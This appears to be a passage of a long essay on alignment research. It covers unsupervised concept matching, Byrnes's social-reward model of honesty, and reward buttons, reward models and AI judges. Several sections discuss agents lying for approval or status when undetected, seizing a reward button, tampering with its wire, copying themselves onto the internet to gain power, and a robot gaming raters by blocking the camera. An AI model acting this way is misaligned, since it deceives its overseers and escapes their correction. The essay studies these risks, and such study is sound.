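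dᵢ(j) = Σₓ P(j | x) eᵢ₋₁(x)

Here P(j | x) is the table's probability that j follows x. If the network is sure that the previous image was a "t", the table predicts an "h" with probability 0.14. Training adjusts the network so that the two predictions agree, by minimising the loss

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ dᵢ(j) eᵢ(j) / Σₖ eₖ(j) ]

where N is the number of images in the batch. The expression in square brackets is a probability. Imagine drawing a letter from the table's prediction dᵢ, then drawing an image from those the network assigns to that letter. The bracket gives the chance that this procedure returns image i.

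Without the sum over k, the network could make the predictions agree trivially, for example by labelling every image "e". With the sum, all N images would share that label equally, and the procedure would have at most a 1/N chance of returning the right one. The loss therefore favours labels that make each letter informative about the next. In the three-letter language, a "b" makes "c" four times as likely as usual, and a network that confuses the letters loses that advantage.

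Most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment, so the team trained 64 networks from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels. This took three GPU-hours for a network with about 50,000 weights, which the team found unsatisfying for such an easy set of images.

### Detecting the word

A hardcoded detector then reads the network's output. For each run of five images, it adds the log probabilities that the first is "f", the second "n", and so on, and reports "fnord" if the total exceeds a threshold. The team set the threshold so that the detector would fire about as often as the word appeared in the test, where half the sequences were "fnord".

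| Method | "fnord", handwriting | "fnord", photographs | Single letters, handwriting | Single letters, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | 99.88% | 85.49% | 82.14% | 23.80% |
| Single-letter frequencies (better of two versions) | 69.08% | 56.08% | 4.47% | 4.74% |
| Same network trained with labels | – | – | 82.26% | 33.36% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 3.85% | 3.85% |

On handwriting, the network recognised single letters almost as well as an identical network trained on labelled examples. It did much worse than the network trained on labels when given photographs, where categories such as "bed" vary more in appearance. Single-letter frequencies were nearly useless. The method also worked for 2,000 other words and random strings, with average accuracies of 99.09% and 83.73% for the two fonts.

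The network could detect a word 85% of the time despite 24% accuracy on single photographs, because the detector combines evidence from five images. Longer words were generally easier to detect. The network also learned common letters first. In one run on photographs, it learned to recognise 12 letters more than half the time, including "n", "o", "r" and "d" but not "f". However, it learned "h" well before "o", which is more than twice as common, probably because "h" so often follows "t".

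These results show a designer can specify a target before training without knowing how the learner will receive or represent it. "Fnord" has no fixed appearance, and the network did not need to see the word during training. However, the team counted the letter pairs in the same source that supplied the training text and did not test the table on other kinds of English.

### Matching two sets of concepts without examples

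Similarity is another kind of relation, besides letter pairs. Researchers can measure it in networks that represent each text or picture as an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for items with similar meanings. If pictures of cats and dogs have similar embeddings and pictures of aeroplanes have different ones, the same is likely to be true of the words "cat", "dog" and "aeroplane".

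Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used such similarities to match ten classes of pictures with ten classes of text. They averaged the embeddings in each class and calculated the distances between classes, separately for pictures and text. They then searched for the pairing that made the two sets of distances agree best. With the DINOv2 family of vision models, the best pairing was up to 80% correct on one set of pictures and 100% on another, compared with 10% by chance.

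Ten classes can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, few enough to check them all. Larger sets need a search, and searches that stopped at a fairly good pairing were often little more accurate than guessing. Accuracy also fell as the number of classes grew, even though the researchers had used the true pairs to select classes that were likely to match. They think a match without supervision is highly unlikely for an abstract concept such as "freedom of speech", which may have no counterpart in a vision model.

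Text embeddings are easier to match with each other than with embeddings of other kinds of data. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system called vec2vec to translate between the embeddings of two language models that had processed different texts. They trained a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and trained vec2vec to make the two indistinguishable. They also trained vec2vec to preserve the similarities between texts and to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other model's embedding space and back.

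To test a translation, the team checked whether the nearest of 8,192 embeddings belonged to the same text. It did more than 90% of the time for most pairs of models, and always for some. On medical records, which differ from the Wikipedia-based training texts, the rate ranged from 1% to 100%. When one of the models was CLIP, which had learned from captioned pictures, the rate ranged from 0% to 72%.

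Jha and colleagues reported the best of several training runs, which does not show how often a run fails. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over runs. It measures error as the fraction of candidates that rank above the correct one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On text, vec2vec's average error was 0.41, while the paper's own method had an error that rounded to 0.0000. The two sets of text embeddings therefore had enough in common for a nearly perfect match, but vec2vec often failed to find it. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) matched words across languages about as well as supervised methods, using few or no known translations.

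The method in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* first sorts each set of embeddings into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities. It then alternates between pairing individual items under the current match and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs. For pictures and captions, the average error was 0.154, so in a set of 1,000 captions about 154 would rank above the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, had an error of 0.0006. The method's matches usually captured the type of scene or object but missed details.

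A designer who used such a match to choose what to reward would need to know whether it was correct. Schnaus and colleagues can't reliably tell from unpaired data whether two sets are similar enough to match. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that the score their search maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong. With seven vision setups and three text models, matching them one pair at a time failed in 68 of 105 cases. They then combined the vision models, which had all processed the same pictures, and did the same with the text models. Matching the two combined sets produced no failures and cut the average error from 0.146 to 0.010. A designer could perhaps combine several world models trained on the same recordings, since features that recur in all of them are less likely to be accidents of one training run.

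### Whether different learners form the same concepts

All of these methods assume that the learner will divide up the world roughly as the designer's description does. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect this. It holds that the structure of the world makes some concepts useful to almost any learner, so very different minds will tend to form them.

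*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions that guarantee one agent's concept can be translated into another's. Roughly, the concept must account for what different parts of the world have in common, and an observer must be able to work it out from any one of those parts. Suppose somebody flips a biased coin 2,000 times. The bias explains why the first thousand flips resemble the second thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate it. Two observers who see different halves should therefore both arrive at the concept of the coin's bias. A person's honesty may approximately satisfy the conditions if it explains what their statements at home and at work have in common. Honesty would satisfy them less well if the person were honest with friends but not with customers. Even when the conditions hold, the agents still have to discover which of their concepts correspond.

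In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They predicted that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations will converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. For evidence, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and each caption's ten nearest in a language model. The two lists overlapped more for stronger language models.

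*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 items are too few to test this. In a set that small, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may simply be the only other car. In a larger set, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When the set was increased to 15 million items, the overlap between picture and text neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger sets. The overlap between pictures and text stayed stable only when the neighbourhoods grew in proportion to the set, and neighbourhoods that large measure agreement on broad categories. Longer captions helped up to about 100 to 250 words, but did not close the gap.

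They also found that agreement with vision models levelled off in recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly defend the original trend. Among 21 language models, those that scored better on a general-knowledge test agreed more with a vision model, provided the captions were clean and informative. The correlation was 0.66 for detailed captions and 0.59 after the team shortened them to a tenth of their length. But this study also used 1,024 items at a time, so it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail. The overlap between pictures and text was a little above 0.3 at best, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind.

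Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent several captions of one scene, and that correcting for this changes which models appear to agree best with vision. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that there is shared structure without accepting Huh's explanation for it.

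The evidence supports matching broad categories between very different learners, and much finer matching between learners that receive the same kind of input. The earlier idea of finding honesty in one trained agent and using it in the next therefore looks more promising if the second agent learns from similar data. The designer could then match the two agents' concepts instead of copying the address of honesty from the first agent.

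### What a designer could write about honesty

A relational description of honesty might begin with statements like these:

- Honest people say what they believe.
- People tend to lie when the truth would cost them something.
- Listeners rely more on speakers whose earlier statements turned out to be true.
- People who discover a lie often become angry and trust the liar less.

These statements use concepts such as belief, cost and trust, which the agent also has to learn. Turner made this objection to defining death by its ingredients. The letter experiment partly answers it, because the network knew none of the letters in advance and the table identified most of them together.

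But a wrong assignment might also fit. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Pickett and colleagues consider a robot that takes "trash" to mean dogs. They suspect, but have not tested, that a large enough web of relations would prevent this, because the robot would have nothing suitable for "leash" or "wag" to mean. As with the button presses, "honest" has a close rival in "seems honest", which fits the last two statements about as well. The first statement in the list separates the two concepts, but only if the agent has a good model of what speakers privately believe. This is a fine distinction, and matching across different kinds of learner has worked best on coarse ones.

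The statistics may also be less stable than those of English spelling. How often people lie, and what happens when others find out, varies between a courtroom, a poker game and a surprise party. A designer would have to choose whose behaviour to count, and the agent might learn among people who behave differently.

The number of concepts is another obstacle. A table of pairs for 26 letters has 676 entries, while Pickett and colleagues calculate that one for 30,000 words would have nearly a billion. Pairs may not be enough, since honesty relates a speaker, a statement and a belief, and a table of all triples of 30,000 words would have 27 trillion entries. In the letter experiment, every image also stood for exactly one of 26 known letters. But an agent might have no concept of honesty, or might have separate concepts for tact, candour and keeping promises, and its concepts may change as it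 learns.

Pickett and colleagues suggest replacing the table with a pretrained language model, which has already learned how thousands of concepts relate. Their loss function would need to change, because it feeds probabilities over letters into the table, and language models normally take definite words. If the new agent also learned from text, its concepts might closely match the language model's. But the designer could then show both systems the same sentences about honesty, and would have little need to match their concepts without examples.

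The detector for "fnord" has no control over its input. Pickett and colleagues propose attaching a reward to it as a next step, but an agent that acts can change what the detector receives. The agent might look for images that the network mistakes for "fnord". An agent whose lies were rarely discovered would see few of the angry reactions that the designer's description associates with lying. The threshold would also be harder to set, because the team knew that half the test sequences contained the word, but nobody knows in advance what share of an agent's statements will be honest, and a reward that worked would raise that share.

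A few known matches can make the search much easier. Given 20 captioned pictures, the method in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* did at least as well as five of seven rival methods given 1,000. In a new agent, hardwired detectors could supply similar matches. For example, a voice detector fires when someone is speaking, which would help link one of the agent's concepts to "speaker" in the designer's description. Belief and honesty have no detectors of their own, so the description would have to connect them to signals such as voices, faces and the sounds of anger or distress.

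## From hardwired social signals to care and honesty

Human brains may already connect honesty to signals such as faces and voices. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brain uses these signals to work out what other people are feeling, then attaches reward to what it infers. A person who grows up with such a reward could come to value honesty even though no circuit detects honesty itself. Byrnes grows less confident with each step beyond the detectors and predictors.

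### Reading another person's feelings

The circuit begins with the signal Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species). Hardwired detectors switch it on when another person is present, and a predictor switches it on at the thought of an absent friend. The signal carries no information about what the other person feels. The cortex may have learned that Zoe is upset, but that knowledge is another unlabelled pattern.

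Byrnes's solution reuses a predictor that the brain has already trained on its own body:

1. The cortex keeps a model of the body's internal state. While a person attends to their body, the model's idea of a racing heart has to agree with signals from the actual heart.
2. A short-term predictor takes this model as its input and learns to anticipate a hardwired signal such as physiological arousal, the state of alertness that comes with a racing heart. What it learns seems trivial, namely that feeling aroused goes with being aroused. But the predictor's output has a fixed meaning, which the patterns in the cortex lack.
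3. Zoe comes into view. The orienting reflex directs attention to her, and the person signal withdraws attention from the body for a fraction of a second.
4. The model of bodily feelings no longer has to match the body, so it settles into whatever state best fits the person's other thoughts. Those thoughts are about Zoe. If she looks tense, the pattern for tension becomes active.
5. The predictor responds to this pattern as it would to the person's own tension. Because the person signal is on, the hardwired circuit treats the output as Zoe's feeling.

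The brain also has to predict how Zoe will affect the person looking at her, and Byrnes proposes a separate predictor for this, which takes visual patterns as its input. Suppose Zoe is a tyrannical boss. This predictor will learn that her arrival usually leads to stress for that person, and will respond even if she is in a good mood. The predictor that takes the model of bodily feelings as its input will respond only if Zoe herself seems stressed. Byrnes guesses that the first predictor is in the amygdala and the second in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex.

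The second predictor learns only while attention is on the body, so thinking about Zoe doesn't retrain it. Byrnes considers this essential. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special circuit, because a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will respond similarly when similar things happen to someone else. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that share some features, such as tofu and feta. If Zoe stubs her toe, an observer's predictor might at first predict pain. But the observer feels no pain, so a predictor that kept learning would soon predict it only when the observer stubs their own toe.

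The method works only for feelings. Someone who takes Zoe's visual perspective may realise that she is looking at a saxophone, but the brainstem can't use that information because it has no signal for saxophones. It does have signals for arousal, pain, body temperature and goosebumps. Byrnes also warns against reading too much into the word "empathy" here, since the process lasts a fraction of a second and may be only a learned association between Zoe and stress.

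### Caring how a friend feels

To turn this reading into a reward, Byrnes adds two more hardwired quantities. One records whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and reverses the sign of the reward for enemies. The other is the observer's own momentary arousal, which reflects how much is at stake in the encounter. If the factors simply multiply, a programmer could write the circuit roughly like this:

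```
def social_reward(senses, body, world_model):
    if not person_signal(senses, world_model):
        pleasure.train(world_model.body_area, target=own_pleasure(body))
        return 0
    theirs = pleasure.predict(world_model.body_area)
    return friend(world_model) * arousal(body) * theirs
```

The code treats every moment without another person as attention to the agent's own body. It reads `body_area`, a region whose location the programmer fixes in advance, although the agent has to learn the patterns inside it. Suppose a neighbour and a boss each score 0.5 as friends and −0.6 for how pleased they seem. If the neighbour produces an arousal of 0.2 and the boss 0.8, the rewards are −0.06 and −0.24, so the boss's displeasure counts four times as much.

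Byrnes doesn't know how the brain classifies someone as a friend. One influence might be whether good things tend to happen when the person is around, including nonsocial things such as getting food when hungry. He guesses that two groups of neurons represent "friend" and "enemy" and inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

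| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to relieve a friend's suffering. Because predictors influence the reward itself, it also responds to a friend who is far away. But it gives people an equally direct reason to avoid thinking about the friend, since that stops the unpleasant feeling. They can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, or is doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend than that people turn their attention away. Part of his explanation is that people like to think of themselves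 as compassionate, because others admire compassion.

Sympathy Reward also doesn't account for what the friend wants. If a perfect antidepressant existed, Sympathy Reward would favour secretly putting it in an unhappy friend's drink. Most people would refuse, which Byrnes attributes mainly to Approval Reward.

### Wanting approval

The same circuit can also produce Approval Reward. Suppose Zoe makes eye contact with Bob. Byrnes thinks the brainstem has a detector for receiving eye contact, which switches on the person signal and raises arousal. Bob's circuit is then especially sensitive to how Zoe feels, at a moment when she is almost certainly thinking about him. The same happens when she says "hey" to him or turns her face towards him. Much of Bob's social reward therefore depends on how people feel while they are thinking about him, and as his value function learns from that reward, he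 comes to seek situations in which they feel good about him.

Sympathy and the desire for approval can differ in strength within one person, even if both come from the same circuit. Byrnes attributes this to differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact will get most of their social reward while others are thinking about them, and will care more about approval. He predicts that this pattern is more common among extraverts and thrill-seekers, whose arousal responses tend to be weak, but he hasn't checked. He suspects the reverse in many autistic people, who may react readily to someone at the edge of their vision but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

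Byrnes originally thought people want approval from those they like or admire. He now thinks the stakes matter more, so a boss's praise can be exciting even if the employee only mildly likes the boss. His nine-year-old craved his parents' laughter and admiration but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him.

Imagined approval produces reward too. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes says this probably happens thousands of times a day, often when nobody else is present. For instance, someone saving for a car gets a little reward each week from imagining how sensible this would look to friends. Byrnes equates this feeling with pride, and thinks it explains how people keep working on plans that won't bring results for years.

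### Honesty without an honesty detector

Suppose Bob tells a friend that he has lost her book, when he could have blamed the post. She is annoyed about the book but warms to him for owning up. His circuit detects her feeling and produces a reward. The value function credits the thoughts active just before the reward, including "I told the truth". If Bob spends years among people who admire honesty, this thought is credited repeatedly. Later, when he is alone and considering a lie, he imagines how his friend would react if she knew. His predictors respond to that thought, and the plan to lie feels bad. Eventually he enjoys thinking of himself as an honest person.

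The reward function in this story takes as input cues such as faces and voices, the state of Bob's body, and the outputs of a few predictors. The concept of honesty appears only in Bob's world model, and his value function learns to favour it. The programmer could in principle write this reward function without being able to write `agent_is_honest`.

But the same history also rewards the thought "I came across as honest". Byrnes expects this thought to be easier to learn, because how Bob comes across affects what his friend does next, and a world model learns whatever helps it predict. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he worries that an AI trained for one person's approval could end up with an ordinary desire for status and be willing to lie for it. The same problem arose when a person pressed a button to reward honesty.

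Byrnes distinguishes Approval Reward from a reward button. If a programmer secretly pressed a button to reward a robot whenever it followed the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to want people to notice it following them, and to deceive people when that worked better. But Approval Reward responds to the person's own thoughts. Bob's friend can't see his plan to lie, but the plan is active in Bob's mind while his predictors produce their outputs, so it can trigger disapproval that nobody expresses. Byrnes says people's considered desires are roughly those that would impress their friends if the friends could read minds.

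This answer depends on what Bob imagines. He feels ashamed if he pictures his friend learning the truth. But nothing in the circuit forces him to picture that, and if he pictures her believing the lie instead, the same predictors should indicate that she is content.

Byrnes therefore prefers another route to honesty, which he calls "desire-first". His example is a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, the man takes up wine because his friends admire connoisseurs. On the desire-first route, he starts out loving the taste. When he meets someone who talks knowledgeably about wine, the pleasure he associates with wine leads him to admire that person. Approval Reward then makes him proud of being a connoisseur, because someone he admires would approve.

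For honesty, the original desire would be a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. An agent that felt these strongly would admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and would take pride in doing the same. Byrnes thinks a second process contributes, in which a person's own excitement about a subject affects how they perceive other people's feelings about it. A child who begs an uninterested adult to watch him beat a video game may be experiencing this. Byrnes used to explain it as the false belief that other people share one's tastes, which a very intelligent AI would soon correct. He now leans towards explaining it as some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which could persist even after the belief was corrected, but he hasn't worked out the details.

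The main evidence for the desire-first route is Byrnes's introspection about his own scrupulous honesty and his urge to share what he has figured out. He admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. The route also seems better suited to some kinds of honesty than others. A love of understanding gives an agent a reason to explain its discoveries accurately, but it is less obvious that it gives the agent a reason to admit that it lost a book.

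On the person-first route, the result depends on the people around the agent. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment. This process can spread ruthlessness, or a fashion such as baggy jeans, as readily as honesty. Byrnes points out that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, whatever their parents would prefer.

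### Why the circuit can't be aimed at status

Alignment researchers have argued about whether evolution gave people an abstract goal. One of them proposed social status as an example. People in very different cultures make years-long plans to gain prestige, and they seek it even on internet forums where they can't see each other's faces. If genes could make people pursue the concept of status, programmers might hope to make an AI pursue honesty.

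Byrnes thinks genes did something less specific. At lunch, Bob might want to sit with the popular children, and at dinner he might dream of being a film star. An observer could call both desires status-seeking, but Bob may have no concept that connects them. A hardwired circuit marks each imagined future as desirable because other people in it feel good about Bob. Similarly, someone could plan to eat meat on some days and vegetables on others without having a general concept of eating.

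Genes can build the drive to be liked because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share a concept of happiness, and a person's own happiness provides a training signal for that concept. Byrnes says this method won't work for arbitrary concepts, such as success in passing on one's genes. He says internet prestige appeals to people because being liked online resembles being liked in person.

His opponent replied that people seek prestige so reliably, and in such varied circumstances, that they probably have an implicit concept of status connected to their planning. Behaviour alone can't settle this, because a learned concept of status and a general drive to be liked would usually lead to the same choices. If Byrnes is right, a designer who copied the circuit could make an agent care about how people feel, but could not choose honesty as the target. Honesty would have to come from the approval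 of people the agent admires, or from its other desires.

### Putting the circuit into a machine

Byrnes doesn't expect AI agents trained by reinforcement learning to have Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He would leave out the two rewards that involve enemies and include both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. An agent with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, since it would care only about people's pleasure. He hopes that pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes would prevent this.

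Ordinary machine learning can already detect human faces and speech, and programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval matters to the agent. It's harder to give the agent labelled concepts of human emotions. The agent could have similar emotions itself and learn from them, as Byrnes thinks people do, but no one has a complete model of human emotions to copy. Alternatively, the agent could learn by watching people, and programmers could then look for the emotion concepts it has learned. Byrnes leans towards this second approach.

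Byrnes's 2026 notes discuss three ways the plan could fail. One concerns who counts as a person. Human cues reliably produce concern for family members and none for bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An agent with cues that were too narrow could be indifferent to human suffering, and one with cues that were too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes cites the former Google engineer Blake Lemoine's attempts to help the chatbot LaMDA as an example of cues that are too broad. Better cues would fix only part of this problem, because an agent that finds suffering unpleasant has a motive to stop seeing the sufferer as a person.

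Another worry is that honesty may depend on some chance that others will find out. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures somebody catching him and feels ashamed. A far more capable agent could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, and picturing being caught might then no longer deter it. The optimist in his dialogue replies that Byrnes feels ashamed even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. This suggests he cares about being honest and not only about his reputation. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could manipulate into approving.

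The pessimist answers that people often behave badly when they have unchecked power or no social contact, so imagined approval may need to be backed up occasionally by real approval. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires it in the right way. His evidence is thin, since no human has ever had as much power over others as a superintelligent machine might have. If the predictors keep learning, repeated undetected lies could also weaken the shame, much as standing on a ladder cured David Burns's fear of heights.

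The last worry is that desires about outcomes may crowd out desires to act well. An agent that wanted a world of pure pleasure and also wanted to respect social norms could gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. The optimist says that an honest agent would notice this and object. He also argues that a strong enough Sympathy Reward would dominate everything and a weak enough one would do nothing, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without dominating. The pessimist accepts this but points out that nobody knows the right setting. Even a setting that is balanced when the agent has little power may become unbalanced as its options grow.

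### The view that affiliation is learned

Some neuroscientists doubt that people are born with social circuitry of this kind. They think that babies learn to value other people because they can't regulate their own bodies. A newborn depends on a caregiver for food, warmth and calm. The caregiver's face, voice and smell regularly come with relief, and the baby's brain learns to expect one from the other. On this view, "mommy" is a learned concept that combines sights and sounds with changes inside the body. In probabilities,

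P(mommy | body, senses) ∝ P(mommy) × P(body | mommy) × P(senses | mommy)

Suppose a baby's brain starts with a 20% expectation that its mother is present. Relief from hunger is six times as likely when she is there as when she is not, and a certain voice is ten times as likely. If both occur, the odds that she is present rise from 1:4 to 15:1, or about 94%. With repetition, the voice alone leads the baby to expect relief. Supporters of this view predict that anything that disrupts the pairing, such as a caregiver's depression, will impair the child's social concepts.

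They point out that brain networks involved in adult social thinking also help regulate the body, and that these networks are largely missing at birth. The main parts of one network don't synchronise until about six months of age. Early care also has lasting effects. Female rats born to inattentive mothers but raised by attentive ones become attentive mothers themselves.

These findings don't exclude Byrnes's circuit. The networks that develop late are mostly in the cortex, which he also thinks learns from scratch, while the circuit he proposes is mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Even supporters of the learning view acknowledge that an inborn circuit may not appear until after some experience. The babies who followed a schematic face at nine minutes old had hardly had time to associate faces with relief, although other studies have found no social preference in newborns. Chicks imprint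 on boxes that give them neither food nor warmth, so at least in birds, attachment doesn't require bodily relief.

The learning view would make the reward function simpler to design, because it could refer only to the agent's own needs, such as a charged battery. People could meet those needs until the agent came to value their company. But temporal-difference learning lowers the value of anything that stops leading to reward, so the attachment might fade once the agent could charge itself. The agent might also value people's presence without caring how they feel.

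### What experiments could test

Existing experiments support the beginning and end of Byrnes's circuit better than the middle. Many animals have inborn behaviours towards their own species, such as mating, fighting and huddling, so their brains must have ways of detecting members of their own species. Some animals also help each other flexibly. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and freed trapped rats only if they were on friendly terms. He accepts that a simpler mechanism could explain this. For example, a happy rat might make a particular squeak that other rats find rewarding. He found no evidence on whether rats make an effort to harm rats they dislike.

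No experiment has identified the signal for thinking of another person, the neurons that distinguish friend from enemy, or the brief withdrawal of attention from the body. Byrnes still called the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* a sketch. He guesses that the signal for thinking of another person is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, which has many small groups of neurons involved in social behaviour. Researchers might locate it by tracing the connections of an innate face detector, or by using a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks could be produced within years.

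If researchers found the signal, they could test the step that matters most for the timing problem. Switching the signal off should reduce an animal's response to a companion's distress without changing its response to its own pain. The companion's distress should also activate a predictor that the animal's own distress had trained. If researchers then forced that predictor to keep learning while the animal watched its companion, the response should fade, which a squeak detector would not explain.

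Another experiment could test Byrnes's account against the view that affiliation is learned. Researchers could raise young animals with companions that provide no food, warmth or comfort, while a machine meets all the young animals' bodily needs. If social reward is inborn, the animals should still work to be near their companions, but if they learn affiliation only through bodily relief, they should prefer the machine.

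## Letting a person or a trained model judge in the agent's place

A programmer who can't write a test for honesty can still ask someone who recognises it. People have the concept before training starts, and so do language models that have already learned from human text. The January reward code could therefore call on an outside judge:

```
def reward(transcript):
    return judge.score(transcript, "Was the agent honest?")
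```

Every name in this code refers to something that already exists when training starts. The judge supplies the concept of honesty, so the programmer doesn't have to find it in the agent's world model.

### A person with a button

The simplest judge is a person who presses a button. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers what a brain-like AGI would learn from this. The programmers first let the agent learn about the world, for instance from videos. They then switch off competing rewards such as curiosity, reset the value function to zero, and give the agent a video feed of the button. Byrnes expects that after a few presses the agent will want more of them, much as an animal wants more of an addictive drug.

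AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, needed millions of rewards to become good at Go. Byrnes doesn't think a brain-like agent would need that many, since one good restaurant meal is enough to make a person plan a return visit. The agent would also easily learn to want its reward button pressed, because the press is conspicuous and comes immediately before the reward.

If the agent trusts the person to keep promises, it will work for button presses. Byrnes imagines giving the agent $100,000 and promising a press if it turns the money into $1 billion. The person would wait a year before pressing, while lawyers and accountants looked for wrongdoing. This arrangement requires no special skill at supervising AI, but it works only while earning the press is easier than seizing the button or manipulating the person. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly notes that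 a hungry dog works harder for its trainer, unless the trainer can't see it or food is lying around.

Byrnes quotes a scheme from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that is meant to make rebelling worth less to an AI than cooperating. The AI would want secret number sequences, which its operators hand out at a steady rate and can destroy quickly. The first sequence provides 99% of all the value the AI could get, the second provides 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose losing the next sequence means losing all later ones, and the risk of losing it is 1% if the AI cooperates and 2% if it rebels. Cooperating is then worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, while rebelling is worth at most 0.98, even if it would secure every later sequence.

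Bostrom notes that the AI might not trust its operators to deliver its reward, and that the scheme assumes they can tell whether the AI's work is good for them. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI a utility function directly, as the scheme requires. He thinks secret sequences would be only slightly better than a button.

Programmers could instead hide the button by pausing the agent after it sends an email, scoring the email, and delivering the reward as the agent resumes. The agent would never see a press, so sending a good email might itself feel satisfying, as food does to a hungry person. Byrnes still expects such an agent to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

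One reader of *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, another 2025 essay by Byrnes, doubted that an agent would go on caring about the button, since a slightly cleverer agent might notice the wire behind it and want to short-circuit that instead. Byrnes replied that understanding how a drug works doesn't make a person addicted. He argued that until the agent has short-circuited the wire, its value function still favours presses, and it may regard tampering as destroying something it values. They disagreed only about whether the agent would want the press or something further along the wire, and neither expected it to value honesty because a person was judging it.

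### A reward model fitted to people's ratings

A person can't watch an agent at every moment. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts people's judgements. They show people two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and ask which is better. The network gives each a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

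If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The agent then learns by reinforcement, with the score as its reward.

Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They needed about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and nobody had to write a definition of a backflip. But when they tried to teach a robot hand to grasp a ball, it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera. The raters judged from the camera's view, where this looked like grasping, so the reward model learned to reward it.

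A reward model also makes mistakes. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes compares it to an image classifier. A program that searches for the picture with the highest banana score finds something strange. An agent that searches equally hard for a high reward will find strange behaviour.

Designers could penalise behaviour unlike anything in the reward model's training data, but this would also discourage good new ideas. A reader of Byrnes's *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), which sets out his main argument against outside judges, proposed a more flexible penalty. The reward model would estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its score. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a new one scores 8 with a standard deviation of 2. After the subtraction, the familiar plan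 scores 2 and the new one scores −2. If a small experiment then reduces the new plan's standard deviation to 0.5, its score rises to 5.5, above the familiar plan's.

This gives the agent a reason to test unusual ideas cautiously. However, it helps only if the reward model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and the raters who saw the robot hand in front of the ball had no reason to be unsure.

### A frozen model that reads a description

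A designer can avoid collecting ratings by using a model that already understands language. Juan Rocamonde and colleagues did this in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their judge was CLIP, the model that learned from captioned pictures, and their agent controlled a simulated humanoid body. For each task they wrote a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". CLIP converted the sentence into an embedding g and a picture of the humanoid into an embedding x. The reward was the cosine similarity of the two:

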